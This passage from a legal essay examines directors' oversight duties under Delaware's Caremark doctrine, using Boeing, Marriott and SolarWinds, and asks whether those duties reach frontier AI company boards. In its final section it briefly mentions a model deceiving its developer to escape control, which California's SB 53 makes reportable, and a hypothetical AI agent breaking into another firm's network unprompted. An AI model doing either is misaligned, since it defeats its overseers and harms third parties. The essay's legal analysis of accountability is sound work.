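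The settlement required Boeing to elect, within a year, another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three such directors on the board. Boeing also agreed to publish annual reports on its safety improvements. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that represented the stockholders, the chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer also had to report to the committee.

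Boeing also had to run an ombudsperson programme for at least five years, for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, a manager, so a concern could fail to reach the committee. To prevent this, the terms that Ombuds Blog (2021) reproduces give the ombudsperson a private meeting with the committee at least once a year, and the right to contact it at any time if managers are not dealing with a problem.

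When Zurn (2026) dismissed the later suit in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, she described how these arrangements worked in practice. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) also compares the two periods.

| | Before the second MAX crash | From 2022 to early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board committee for airplane safety | None | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
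| Safety at full board meetings | No regular time | Discussed at every meeting |
| Managers' reports on safety | When the chief executive chose to write | Regular reports on risks, recent incidents, repairs to defective work and employees' concerns |
| First contact after an accident | A half-page email a week after the Lion Air crash | A committee meeting within a day of the 2024 accident |
| Chair of the board | The chief executive | A separate person |

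The directors therefore heard far more about safety than their predecessors had, including bad news. In June 2023 managers told the committee that rework (repairs to earlier defects) in the airliner division had risen by 2.4% since 2022. Reports to the audit committee described a problem with "stamping", in which employees certify manufacturing steps incorrectly. The rate had stayed level from 2021 to 2023, and according to the 2023 report, efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement.

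### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel called a door plug flew off at about 15,000 feet and left a hole in the side of the cabin. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to missing bolts. The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton with defective rivets. To reach the rivets, Boeing's workers removed the four bolts that held the door plug in place and opened it. Nobody on the job that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs. Workers replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. They made no record of the removal and nobody did a quality inspection, so later inspectors had no reason to look for the bolts. In its final report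 of June 2025, the NTSB treated the episode as a symptom of "systemic nonconformance issues" rather than one crew's mistake.

By March 2024, FAA auditors had also identified 97 alleged failures to comply with requirements at Boeing's and Spirit's factories. The agency had already grounded 171 planes and capped MAX production at 38 a month.

In February 2024, a separate panel of experts reviewing Boeing's safety culture reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and doubts among employees about whether they could report problems without retaliation. The FAA had convened the panel under a 2020 law before the accident. These findings matter for judging the reforms because the board learned about employees' concerns mainly through managers. The committee learned from one update that fewer employees had used Boeing's internal reporting channel in 2023 than in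 2022. That could mean employees had fewer concerns or were more afraid to raise them.

The accident was expensive for Boeing but, as far as the public record shows, not for its directors personally. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement that spared it prosecution over the MAX. A judge rejected the plea deal that followed, and in May 2025 the company signed a new agreement with another $444.5 million for the families of the crash victims.

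### The later suits

Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma led the new oversight suit in Delaware. The funds could not plausibly claim that the board lacked a reporting system, so they argued that directors had ignored dozens of red flags in the reports the board received. Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026 because she found no sign of bad faith.

Zurn thought many of the alleged warnings described business risks, such as inexperienced workers and late parts, which judges leave to directors. Those warnings did not describe violations of positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations. Others concerned compliance problems, such as tools or debris left inside aircraft, but the stockholders had not connected these to the door plug. She called much of what remained "yellow flags" because managers had reported each problem along with their plan to fix it.

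The stockholders' best argument concerned removal records. The workers who opened the door plug made no record of it, and the board's risk reports for 2022 and 2023 had mentioned FAA investigations and formal compliance notices. But the stockholders did not allege facts showing that the directors knew the investigations and notices were about removal records. Zurn's conclusion follows from the requirement of scienter, but the result is uncomfortable because a careful director would have asked what the FAA was investigating, and a report that left out the subject protected the board better than a specific one would have.

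She was also fairly generous to the directors about stamping. They knew that managers had worked on the problem for two years without much success, and many people would then have asked for a different plan. But failing to ask is at most careless, and the managers had explained the causes they had found and the training they had added.

The stockholders also alleged that the board had knowingly approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn found the opposite in their own complaint, which described how managers had marked staffing, quality and supplies as risks in December 2022 and had moved the target of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to mid-2023.

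Lawyers drew different lessons from the ruling. Debevoise & Plimpton presented it as proof of the value of engaged oversight, while *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a law-firm memorandum on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, stressed the narrowing of liability. Both readings are fair. Directors who receive detailed safety reports, with a plan attached to each problem, now have a strong defense even if the plans are not working.

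Investors have also sued over what Boeing told them about safety, with mixed results. A federal judge in Virginia let a class action go ahead in September 2024, but an appeals court withdrew its class status in July 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). In Illinois, another judge dismissed claims over 251 statements linked to the door plug, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action*. A federal derivative suit over the directors' role in allegedly misleading statements survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024. Zurn did not think that suit made the directors unable to judge the oversight claims impartially, because misdescribing oversight is different from failing to provide it.

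### What one company's history can show

The door plug blowout does not by itself show that the reforms failed. A board committee does not inspect individual bolts, but it can ask whether the factory properly records removed parts, press managers to fix the process, and slow production if they don't. This work may lower the risk of an accident without preventing a particular one.

A single accident is also weak evidence about risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Boeing would have had a serious manufacturing accident once every eight years on average without the committee, and that the committee either halved this rate or had no effect. Over the four years and five months between the committee's creation and the door plug blowout, the chance of at least one accident would be about 42% if the committee had no effect and about 24% if it halved the rate. Someone who initially thought the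 two possibilities equally likely would still see about a 36% chance that the committee had halved the rate after learning of an accident.

Several years without an accident would not have proved that the suit worked, either. During the same period, Boeing was under a criminal settlement that required compliance reforms, had agreed with the FAA to supervise its suppliers more closely, and lost many experienced workers in the pandemic. Nobody can separate the effect of the board's reforms from the effects of these other changes by looking at Boeing alone.

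The figures on rework and stamping are more direct evidence, because they track factory work over time. Based on them, better reporting to the board appears not to have fixed two known problems by the end of 2023. But the stockholders chose those figures to support their case, and the numbers might have been worse without the board's attention. The change in the information directors received is much easier to establish than any change in the safety of the planes.

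## How boards change their oversight and their minutes in response

The threat of a Caremark suit gives directors conflicting incentives about what to record. If the minutes don't mention a risk, a judge may infer that the board neglected it, so directors benefit from recording that they discussed it. But stockholders also have to show scienter, and a director's written concerns can help them do so, as Arthur Collins's email did in the Boeing ruling. Directors can compromise by keeping sanitized minutes, which record the formalities of oversight but omit doubts, disagreement and bad news. Such minutes are safer for directors than no minutes, though not as safe as some other kinds.

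### What each kind of record does in court

The effects in this table follow from how Delaware's judges have reasoned in oversight cases, and none of them is a fixed rule.

| What the record contains | Prong one: was there a reporting system? | Prong two: did directors ignore a warning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full account of a safety report, the directors' questions and the follow-up | Strong evidence of a system | Proves that directors knew of the problem, but also that they responded |
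| A bare agenda line, such as "safety update" | Some evidence of a system, but weak if the item was brief or rare | Shows neither what directors learned nor what they did |
| One director's dissent | Shows that the board discussed the risk | Helps to prove that everyone present knew of it, and may protect the dissenter |
| A warning without any follow-up | Shows that bad news reached the board | Most dangerous for directors, because it proves knowledge and suggests inaction |
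| Nothing | Supports an inference that no system existed | Makes knowledge hard to prove, unless the warning was public or turns up elsewhere |

A recorded warning is good evidence that a reporting system worked, because it shows that bad news reached the board. Blue Bell's minutes contained no such news before the recalls. But if a board's minutes record a warning and never mention it again, stockholders can prove that the directors knew of it and ask the judge to infer that they ignored it.

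The safest minutes for directors pair each warning with management's plan for dealing with it, as the records of Boeing's later board did. But a plan is much easier to write down than to carry out, and it protects the directors as soon as it is in the minutes.

Suppose one of nine directors wants the minutes to show that she opposed a product launch on safety grounds. The entry would be some evidence that she took her duty seriously, though it might not protect her from liability if she did nothing more. It would also show that her eight colleagues heard the objection and went ahead. A stockholder trying to show demand futility could rely heavily on that entry to disqualify half the board. Her colleagues therefore have a strong reason to talk her out of recording her dissent, or to settle the argument before the meeting.

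### When ritual is the cheapest choice

A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, can show when directors would choose real oversight over ritual oversight, meaning committees, briefings and minutes that nobody uses to challenge managers. The board can also choose no oversight. The directors' expected cost is the cost of the oversight plus their expected loss from a claim, which is the chance of a disaster, times the chance that a claim then survives a motion to dismiss, times a loss of 100.

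| | Chance of disaster | Chance that a claim survives | Cost of oversight | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real oversight | 2% | 10% | 3 | 3.2 |
| Ritual oversight | 4% | 20% | 1 | 1.8 |
| No oversight | 4% | 90% | 0 | 3.6 |

For real oversight, the expected loss from litigation is 0.02 × 0.10 × 100, or 0.2, and the oversight itself adds 3. Ritual oversight gives the directors the lowest total loss, even though it does nothing to prevent a disaster in this model. Without the threat of a suit, they would choose no oversight at all. The threat moves them only as far as ritual oversight, because real oversight would reduce their expected litigation losses by another 0.6 but add 2 for the oversight itself.

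Real oversight becomes the cheapest option only when claims against boards with ritual oversight survive more than 55% of the time. Judges would achieve little by simply letting more suits through, because the result depends mainly on whether courts can tell real oversight from ritual. If judges raised the survival rate equally for both kinds of board, both rates would have to rise by 70 percentage points, to 80% for real oversight and 90% for ritual, before directors became indifferent between them.

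Which option is best for directors also depends on how much they stand to lose. With the survival rates in the table, real oversight would be best for them if that loss were above about 333. If insurance reduced the loss below about 36, they would do best with no oversight.

The strongest objection to the model is that directors suffer from a disaster even if nobody sues them. They may own stock, care about their reputations, or not want anyone to die. If a disaster harms them by more than 70 in these ways, real oversight is the better choice for them even with the original survival rates, because it halves the chance of a disaster. Many directors of companies that make planes or food probably care that much. The model fits better where a disaster seems remote or its victims are far away, or where directors can't tell whether their oversight is preventing anything.

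Directors whose oversight is only a ritual may also believe that it is real. They would then lack scienter, the knowledge that they were failing in their duties, and a judge would have to dismiss the claim even after seeing that the oversight was useless. So the legal standard, as well as the evidence, limits how often claims against such boards survive a motion to dismiss.

### Marriott's briefings

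Four weeks after the Boeing ruling, another judge of the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against Marriott's directors. Marriott had bought Starwood, a rival hotel company, for $13 billion in September 2016. In 2018 it discovered that hackers had been in Starwood's guest reservation database since 2014, and that November it announced that the breach had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

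*Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (Will, 2021) describes what the directors had heard, using roughly 3,000 pages of board-level documents on cybersecurity that the stockholder who sued had obtained through a Section 220 demand. In February 2017 the audit committee learned that internal auditors had rated Marriott's cybersecurity "Needs Improvement" and that its plan for responding to incidents was out of date. Two days later the chief information officer told the full board that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standard, to encrypt card data throughout the payment process, or to replace sensitive data with symbols (tokenization). His presentation also listed recommendations from the consulting firm PwC and the steps managers intended to take. The full board received its next cybersecurity update a year later. Managers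 then expected to finish moving Starwood's systems to Marriott's standards in September 2019.

Will called the prong one argument "meritless". Marriott's board and its audit committee had received regular briefings and yearly risk assessments, and the company had hired outside consultants and auditors. The reports that the stockholder called red flags had reached the board, which was evidence of a working system. Marriott's yearly assessments covered the risk that led to the disaster, unlike Boeing's yearly risk review as Boeing's stockholders described it.

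The prong two claim failed because the stockholder did not allege that the directors had known of any violation of positive law. Card companies impose the industry's security standard by contract, so breaking it is not illegal. Britain's data protection regulator later fined Marriott £18.4 million, but the fine did not show that the directors had knowingly allowed a violation. Managers had also told the board they were addressing the weaknesses, and the directors had no reason to doubt them. With hindsight, Will thought their plan to fix the weaknesses was "probably too slow", and she accepted that the breach was arguably preventable. But she distinguished "a flawed effort" from "a deliberate failure to act", and only the second is bad faith.

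Marriott's records fit an attentive board and a passive one almost equally well. A more demanding board might not have waited a year for its next full briefing, especially with some of Starwood's old systems still in use. But Will did not have to decide which kind of board Marriott had, because passive directors who trust a plausible plan are at worst careless. If she was right about the law, and I think the precedents support her, a board that hears warnings and receives plans only as a formality will usually win.

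The court never ruled on the merits of the directors' weakest decision. Marriott's board had ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016 but ordered no specific check of Starwood's cybersecurity before buying it. The stockholder sued over this in December 2019, more than three years after the events, and Vice Chancellor Will held that the claim was too late. Nearly eleven months had passed between the Section 220 demand and the suit, and she refused to pause the time limit for that period. Stockholders who follow the courts' advice to inspect company records first can therefore run out of time to sue.

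A similar suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds also failed at the first stage. The company's stock price had fallen 40% after it disclosed a cyberattack, according to *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022). *The Board of Directors' Duty of Oversight and Cybersecurity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) treated the Marriott ruling as reassuring for boards that set up reasonable procedures and oversee them. But Will stressed that Marriott was the victim of a crime. A judge might be less forgiving if a company's own product had caused the harm.

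### What lawyers tell boards to write

Law firms publish a good deal of advice on minutes, partly to attract clients. This advice shows what boards hear from their lawyers, but not what the boards then do. The legal scholar Roy Shapira reports in *Corporate Law, Retooled* that after *Marchand* and *Clovis* the large firms all wrote to their clients about a stricter era. They advised boards to work harder on compliance and to keep a better paper trail.

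After the Boeing ruling, Radin and Glasser warned that stockholders would argue, often successfully, "that what isn't documented didn't happen". They expected judges to assume that a subject with a five-minute slot on the agenda got five minutes of discussion. If the word "safety" appears only in passing, a judge may infer that the directors discussed it only briefly. They also told boards to review their reporting systems and, in a crisis, to challenge management at once.

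*Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) includes sample minutes for companies that might exaggerate their use of AI. The inadequate example records that the chief technology officer gave an update and the board took no action. In the protective example, a committee receives a quarterly risk assessment, asks about a backlog in checking the company's models, requests written answers within 30 days and schedules a follow-up.

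The second entry is clearly better evidence of oversight, and writing it may improve the oversight too. Once the minutes record a 30-day deadline, somebody has to answer the question, because otherwise the board has a recorded warning that nobody followed up. A director who wants managers to act can use the minutes to hold them to the deadline. But a company secretary could write the same entry after a two-minute exchange, and repeat it almost word for word every quarter. A judge would learn more from the written answers and from whether the backlog shrank.

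Coleman and colleagues add that giving the judge its full records helps a company only if those records are "clean". They appear to mean accurate records that include known problems, since they want the technology chief's cautions in the file. A nervous board could easily read "clean" as free of bad news.

None of these lawyers tells directors not to put their worries in writing. A lawyer who gives that advice would probably do so in private, so published memos are likely to overstate how much lawyers favor full records.

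### What researchers have measured

The idea of ritual oversight is older than *Marchand*. In 2003 the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American law rewards companies for having compliance programmes despite little evidence that they reduce misconduct. She thought many of these programmes might be for show. Her argument was about compliance programmes in general, but it applies equally well to board committees and minutes.

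A judge would need to know what ordinary oversight looks like to recognise a ritual in the minutes. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) provides some of the best evidence on that. It uses uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake, covering one year per company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes fill 4,758 pages, cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and record what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand.

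About two-thirds of the items concerned supervising management. Managers gave the board more than one option on only 1% of items. Boards disagreed wholly or partly with the chief executive in 2.5% of votes according to the paper's text, or 3.3% according to its abstract. Directors asked for more information or a later update on 8% of items, and took initiative of their own on 8.1%. Yet in 63% of meetings they did at least one of these two things or voted against the chief executive's wishes.

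These boards were fairly active over a whole meeting but quiet on most individual items. If a board hears eight quarterly safety reports over two years, and each has an independent 8% chance of prompting directors to ask for more information, there is about a 51% chance that they never ask. Safety reports may well draw more questions than the average item, but a judge still shouldn't treat a run of reports without recorded questions as strong evidence that the reports were a formality. A lack of dissent doesn't prove much either, since dissent was rare on these boards.

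The study cannot show how the threat of a suit changes minutes. Ministers appointed the directors, the companies were not subject to Delaware law, and the minutes were far fuller than the short summaries American boards usually keep. They also contained things a board might prefer to leave out, including, in at least two cases, that the board had forced out a chief executive when no public information showed it.

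*The Paradox of Delaware's "Tools at Hand" Doctrine* (Cox, Martin and Thomas, 2020) counts 53 stockholder suits for books and records from 1981 to 1994, and 699 Section 220 suits against corporations from 2004 to 2018, all but eight of which sought books and records. There were more inspections than suits, because companies often hand over some documents without being sued. A board in 2018 therefore had much more reason than one in 1990 to expect that a stockholder's lawyer would someday read its minutes.

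Cox and colleagues also report that stockholders who inspected records before suing did better in their suits than those who sued without inspecting, and that many inspections led to no suit. This fits the view that records help separate strong claims from weak ones. But stockholders with strong claims and careful lawyers may be more likely to inspect first, so inspection may not have caused all the difference.

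Shapira argues that inspections deter misconduct partly through embarrassment, because the documents can revive a scandal that the public had half forgotten. By 2016 Blue Bell was again the fifth-largest ice cream maker in the United States, but the stockholder's suit later brought the outbreak back into the news, and this time the coverage focused on the board's neglect. In the model, such embarrassment would increase the loss from a surviving claim and make real oversight more attractive.

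Shapira's evidence for an effect on directors' behaviour is less direct. He cites studies of mergers, which found that directors worked just as hard and got equally good results after a 2015 ruling made merger suits easier to dismiss. He credits the growth of inspections with keeping pressure on directors, but the studies would have found the same thing if the threat of a suit had never affected directors much. He also concedes that wider inspection may lead companies to invest too much in paper trails.

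None of these works compares boards' minutes before and after *Marchand* or SB 21, or estimates how often claims against ritual boards survive. Researchers could look for new safety committees in companies' public filings, but they would need private minutes, and ideally recordings, to find out whether directors were asking harder questions or only writing down more of the questions they asked.

### How SB 21 changes the incentives

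SB 21 gives boards another reason to keep complete minutes, since a company without them may have to produce a substitute. Holmes and colleagues advise companies to write detailed minutes at the time of each meeting, attach the important board papers, make sure both match what the company says in public, and resist requests for emails. A board that used to make decisions informally now has more reason to hold a formal meeting, where all the directors see the same papers and can question managers together.

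But because emails are now much harder to obtain before a suit, directors can also keep the minutes reassuring and discuss their doubts by email. Stockholders would then have less to compare the minutes with. If this lowers the survival rate for claims against ritual boards in the model from 20% to 15%, the cost of ritual falls from 1.8 to 1.6. A board with no oversight is still badly exposed because its formal records are bare. SB 21 thus weakens the penalty for having misleading records while largely preserving the penalty for having none.

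Protecting emails could plausibly improve oversight, because a director who is less afraid that stockholders will read her messages may warn the chief executive about a product earlier. But an email to one person is a poor substitute for raising the matter at a meeting, because the other directors may never see it and nobody has to report back on it at the next meeting.

Directors also can't be sure how much the statute protects them. Meyer, in *Blunting the "Tools at Hand"*, predicts that its many ambiguities will lead to more litigation over Section 220 demands. Plaintiffs can still obtain directors' emails later in a suit through ordinary discovery.

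## Whether the oversight duty reaches frontier AI boards

The threat of a Caremark suit can influence an AI company's directors only if a stockholder could bring one that might survive a motion to dismiss. Most of the leading developers are Delaware companies, and Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it many more stockholders. A stockholder would have more difficulty showing that directors neglected a legal obligation rather than a business risk, mainly because of a 2022 ruling on the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The neglect must also have cost the company money, regardless of any harm to others.

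### Where the companies are incorporated

Stanford Law School's post *The Ungovernable Machine* notes that almost all the companies closest to building self-improving AI systems are incorporated in Delaware. Microsoft and xAI are the main exceptions.

| Company | State and form | Stock market listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
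| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Announced a confidential filing in June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Delaware corporation | Listed |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Listed |
| Microsoft | Washington corporation | Listed |
| xAI | Founded in Nevada, now part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Its directors still owe the ordinary duty of loyalty, so the Caremark cases apply to them as they did to Boeing's directors.

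The law for Microsoft is similar but less certain. Washington's Supreme Court adopted Delaware's approach to demand futility in 2009, and Washington judges often look to Delaware's decisions on directors' duties but are free to depart from them. SB 21 does not govern inspections of Microsoft's records.

SpaceX's directors have much more protection. Stockholders of a Texas corporation must always make a written demand on the board before bringing a derivative suit, and cannot argue that a demand would be futile. A 2025 Texas statute also lets a listed company set a minimum stake for bringing such a suit, up to 3% of its stock. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If SpaceX adopted the 3% maximum, stockholders would together need about $53 billion of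 its stock to sue. Texas also excludes emails and text messages from stockholder inspection unless they carry out a corporate action.

In Nevada, where xAI began, directors owe damages only for a breach that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A stockholder with a Caremark claim would have to argue that consciously neglecting oversight is intentional misconduct. The stockholder would not need that argument in Delaware, because conscious neglect is already bad faith there.

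Companies can also move their incorporation to another state, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas. A Delaware judge who was strict with AI directors might therefore affect fewer of them than expected.

### Who can inspect the records and sue

Before a company goes public, its stockholders are mostly founders, employees, investment funds and business partners. Delaware's inspection law, section 220, also covers private companies, and Sidley (2026) reports that a magistrate recently applied the amended version to one in *Mendoza v. Distributed Creation*. But private companies sometimes ask employees and investors to waive their inspection rights, and a stockholder who has done so may have to contest the waiver before seeing any minutes.

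The largest investors are also unlikely to sue. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic stock worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and they do business with the company. A public fight over safety would damage their investment. Large investors may even press a board not to act on safety concerns. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 over concerns about integrity and safety, he was back within days and the board had to resign. Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes this to pressure from Microsoft.

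A public listing opens a company's shares to the pension funds that usually bring oversight suits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially submitted a registration document but that a listing might "be a while", according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

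Delaware requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong, so a fund that first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 could not sue over a failure that ended that summer. It could sue over neglect that continued after it bought, and SB 21 would let it inspect board minutes from earlier years to show how long the neglect had lasted. Employees and early investors could sue over earlier events.

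Anthropic's public stockholders can't outvote its founders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A derivative suit is one of their few ways to challenge the board, and an investor with only a few shares can bring one. The trust, an independent body, can elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters through a single share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that share in a later draft of the registration statement but not in the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

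The trust's role could make that suit harder to start. To sue without first making a demand on a board of seven, a stockholder must cast doubt on the impartiality of four directors. If all four trust-elected directors were impartial, the suit would fail even if the other three were not. The stockholder could not easily argue that the trust's directors owed their seats to the founders. But a claim that the whole board had neglected safety would put the trust's directors at risk of liability too, and so could disqualify them in the same way as Boeing's directors.

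Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue to enforce the balancing duty, but section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to own a minimum stake. In a private company, that is 2% of the stock. In a listed company, it is the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. Now that the company is listed, plaintiffs would need only about 24,000 shares at that price, which a pension fund could easily hold.

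This right is limited. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests properly is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of exculpation. If the charter has the usual exculpation clause, the director therefore owes no damages, though a court could still order the board to change course. The company's public benefit also gives people outside it no right to sue. Anthropic cites the limits of this form of accountability as a reason for creating its trust. A stockholder who wants damages for neglected safety would do better to bring a Caremark claim, which requires no minimum holding.

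### SolarWinds and the need for a broken law

AI safety is probably mission critical at a company that does little except build AI. Anthropic, like Blue Bell, has one main line of business. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), it has publicly warned that its technology could one day kill up to 8 billion people. Directors who approved such warnings would find it hard to claim they thought safety was a side issue.

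The case is less obvious for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which earn most of their money from other products. But AmerisourceBergen had several businesses too, and the oversight claim over its cancer drugs survived in *Teamsters v. Chou*. The Stanford post adds that if a company uses one self-improving system to build all its products, a fault in that system could damage all of them at once. On that reasoning, having many products would make the risk more important.

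Even so, a mission-critical risk may not be enough to sustain a claim. Hackers whom the complaint described as Russian put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' main product, affecting up to 18,000 customers. SolarWinds discovered the attack in December 2020. Stockholders sued its directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, but Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 (*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*).

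According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in those twenty-six months. The directors had assigned the subject to two committees. One of them heard a management briefing in February 2019 and learned that the company had used its procedure for security incidents 94 times the year before. The slides listed a possible follow-up in January, but nobody scheduled it. Neither committee reported to the board. The company also used the password "solarwinds123" until November 2019, and an outsider had to point this out to its technology staff.

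Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company like SolarWinds, but found that the stockholders had not plausibly alleged that the company broke any law. They cited a 2018 release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it dealt with what companies should disclose about cybersecurity, not how they should protect themselves. They also cited a guide from the New York Stock Exchange, but did not allege that it was binding. Without a legal requirement, crime was a business risk, and judges normally let directors decide how much to spend on preventing it.

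He wrote that no Delaware case had imposed liability for neglecting a business risk, but that he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith led to it. SolarWinds, unlike Blue Bell, was the victim of a crime by outsiders, and he also doubted whether such a crime was closely enough connected to the board's conduct.

Glasscock left those questions open and decided the case on the usual two prongs. He found that the board had a reporting system, though a poor one, because both committees were real and one had discussed the subject. He considered the briefing oversight rather than a red flag, and nobody had told the directors about the password. He thought a prudent director would have worried about hearing nothing for twenty-six months, but that failing to ask for a report was carelessness, not bad faith. He also refused to treat the creation of a cybersecurity committee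 after the attack as an admission that the old arrangements had failed. The Delaware Supreme Court decided the appeal, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, in May 2023, and the Stanford post reports that the dismissal stood.

The ruling suggests that an AI company's board could defeat a prong one claim even if its safety committee met, heard only one briefing and then dropped the subject, at least if the period was short and no law was broken. Boeing's board had no safety committee.

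The case also shows a weakness in inferring that a board never discussed a subject because the records the company produced don't mention it. After the stockholders filed a complaint alleging that the audit committee never discussed cybersecurity, SolarWinds produced minutes of a discussion in April 2020. Courts assume that a company will hand over any document that clears its directors, but SolarWinds had simply failed to include these minutes in its earlier Section 220 production. Glasscock did not need to decide whether the minutes counted, because the directors won without them.

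Under this reasoning, an AI company's position would depend on how the harm came about. If a criminal stole a model, or used one to plan an attack, the directors could compare themselves to SolarWinds' board. If the company's own AI agent broke into another firm's network without anyone telling it to, stockholders could more easily compare the case to Blue Bell, because the danger came from the company's own product. The stockholders would still need to identify a law the company broke, and many computer crimes require intent, which is hard to prove when no person intended the break-in.

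### Whether the new AI laws supply what was missing

SolarWinds' stockholders had only guidance to rely on. Since then, legislators have passed binding rules for companies that develop the most capable models.

| Law | Main safety duties | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and report critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
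| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 is the most useful of these to a stockholder today. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. According to the Stanford post, this duty covers experiments with self-improving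 systems before any public release.

For a Caremark claim, the most important requirement is that a company follow its own framework. Ignoring a published security policy in 2020 meant breaking a promise, but a large AI developer that ignores its published framework now violates California law. A judge could no longer dismiss a claim about that violation on the ground that safety was purely a business risk.

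But the company writes the framework. Skipping a test is a clear violation if the company promised that a separate team would test every model before employees use it, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only to consider appropriate testing. SB 53 limits how little a framework can say by requiring it to address certain subjects, but a lawyer worried about oversight suits still has a reason to keep the promises vague.

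The stockholder must also connect the broken rule to the loss. Suppose a company reports an incident to California three weeks late, and an unrelated flaw in the same model causes a disaster a year later. The late report was illegal but did not cause the disaster. The 2026 suit over Boeing's door plug failed partly on this point. The stockholder in the AI example would have a much stronger claim if the company had skipped a test that would have caught the flaw.

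Even a clear violation of SB 53 does not show that directors acted in bad faith. The Stanford post advises plaintiffs to treat a breach as one fact among several, not a sufficient basis for liability, and this seems right. In a memo on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Sullivan & Cromwell interprets Zurn's 2026 ruling as holding that directors are not liable if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their oversight duties. The firm represented Boeing and its directors, but its interpretation fits the scienter requirement. Directors can usually claim such a belief if they receive an apparently sound yearly report that the company is following its framework.

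If no such report exists, stockholders have a better argument under prong one. As at Blue Bell, managers' compliance would not show that the board had tried to monitor safety. An AI company could file every document that California requires while its directors never ask whether anyone follows the framework. SB 53 would then help stockholders show that the directors had legal compliance to monitor and made no effort to do so.

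Breaking European law could cost more. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. But a fine alone would not show that the directors had knowingly allowed a violation, which is the same problem Marriott's stockholders faced.

The RAISE Act cannot support a claim about conduct in 2026, because its duties had not begun. Likewise, a bill such as Illinois' SB 315 can supply positive law only for conduct after its duties take effect. Stockholders can also base claims on older privacy, consumer protection, computer crime or copyright laws if an AI company breaks them. These laws apply to AI developers even though no federal statute covers AI safety as a whole.

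### Arguments for a wider duty

Some writers think existing oversight law already reaches AI, with or without a specific statute. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI's potential harms are so severe that they could be the "extreme hypothetical" Glasscock had in mind. That reading is generous, because Glasscock was imagining extreme bad faith by directors, not an extreme disaster, and the severity of a disaster does not show that directors knowingly neglected the risk. Severity matters more indirectly, because directors who have been told that a product might kill thousands of people will find it harder to explain why they never asked about it again.

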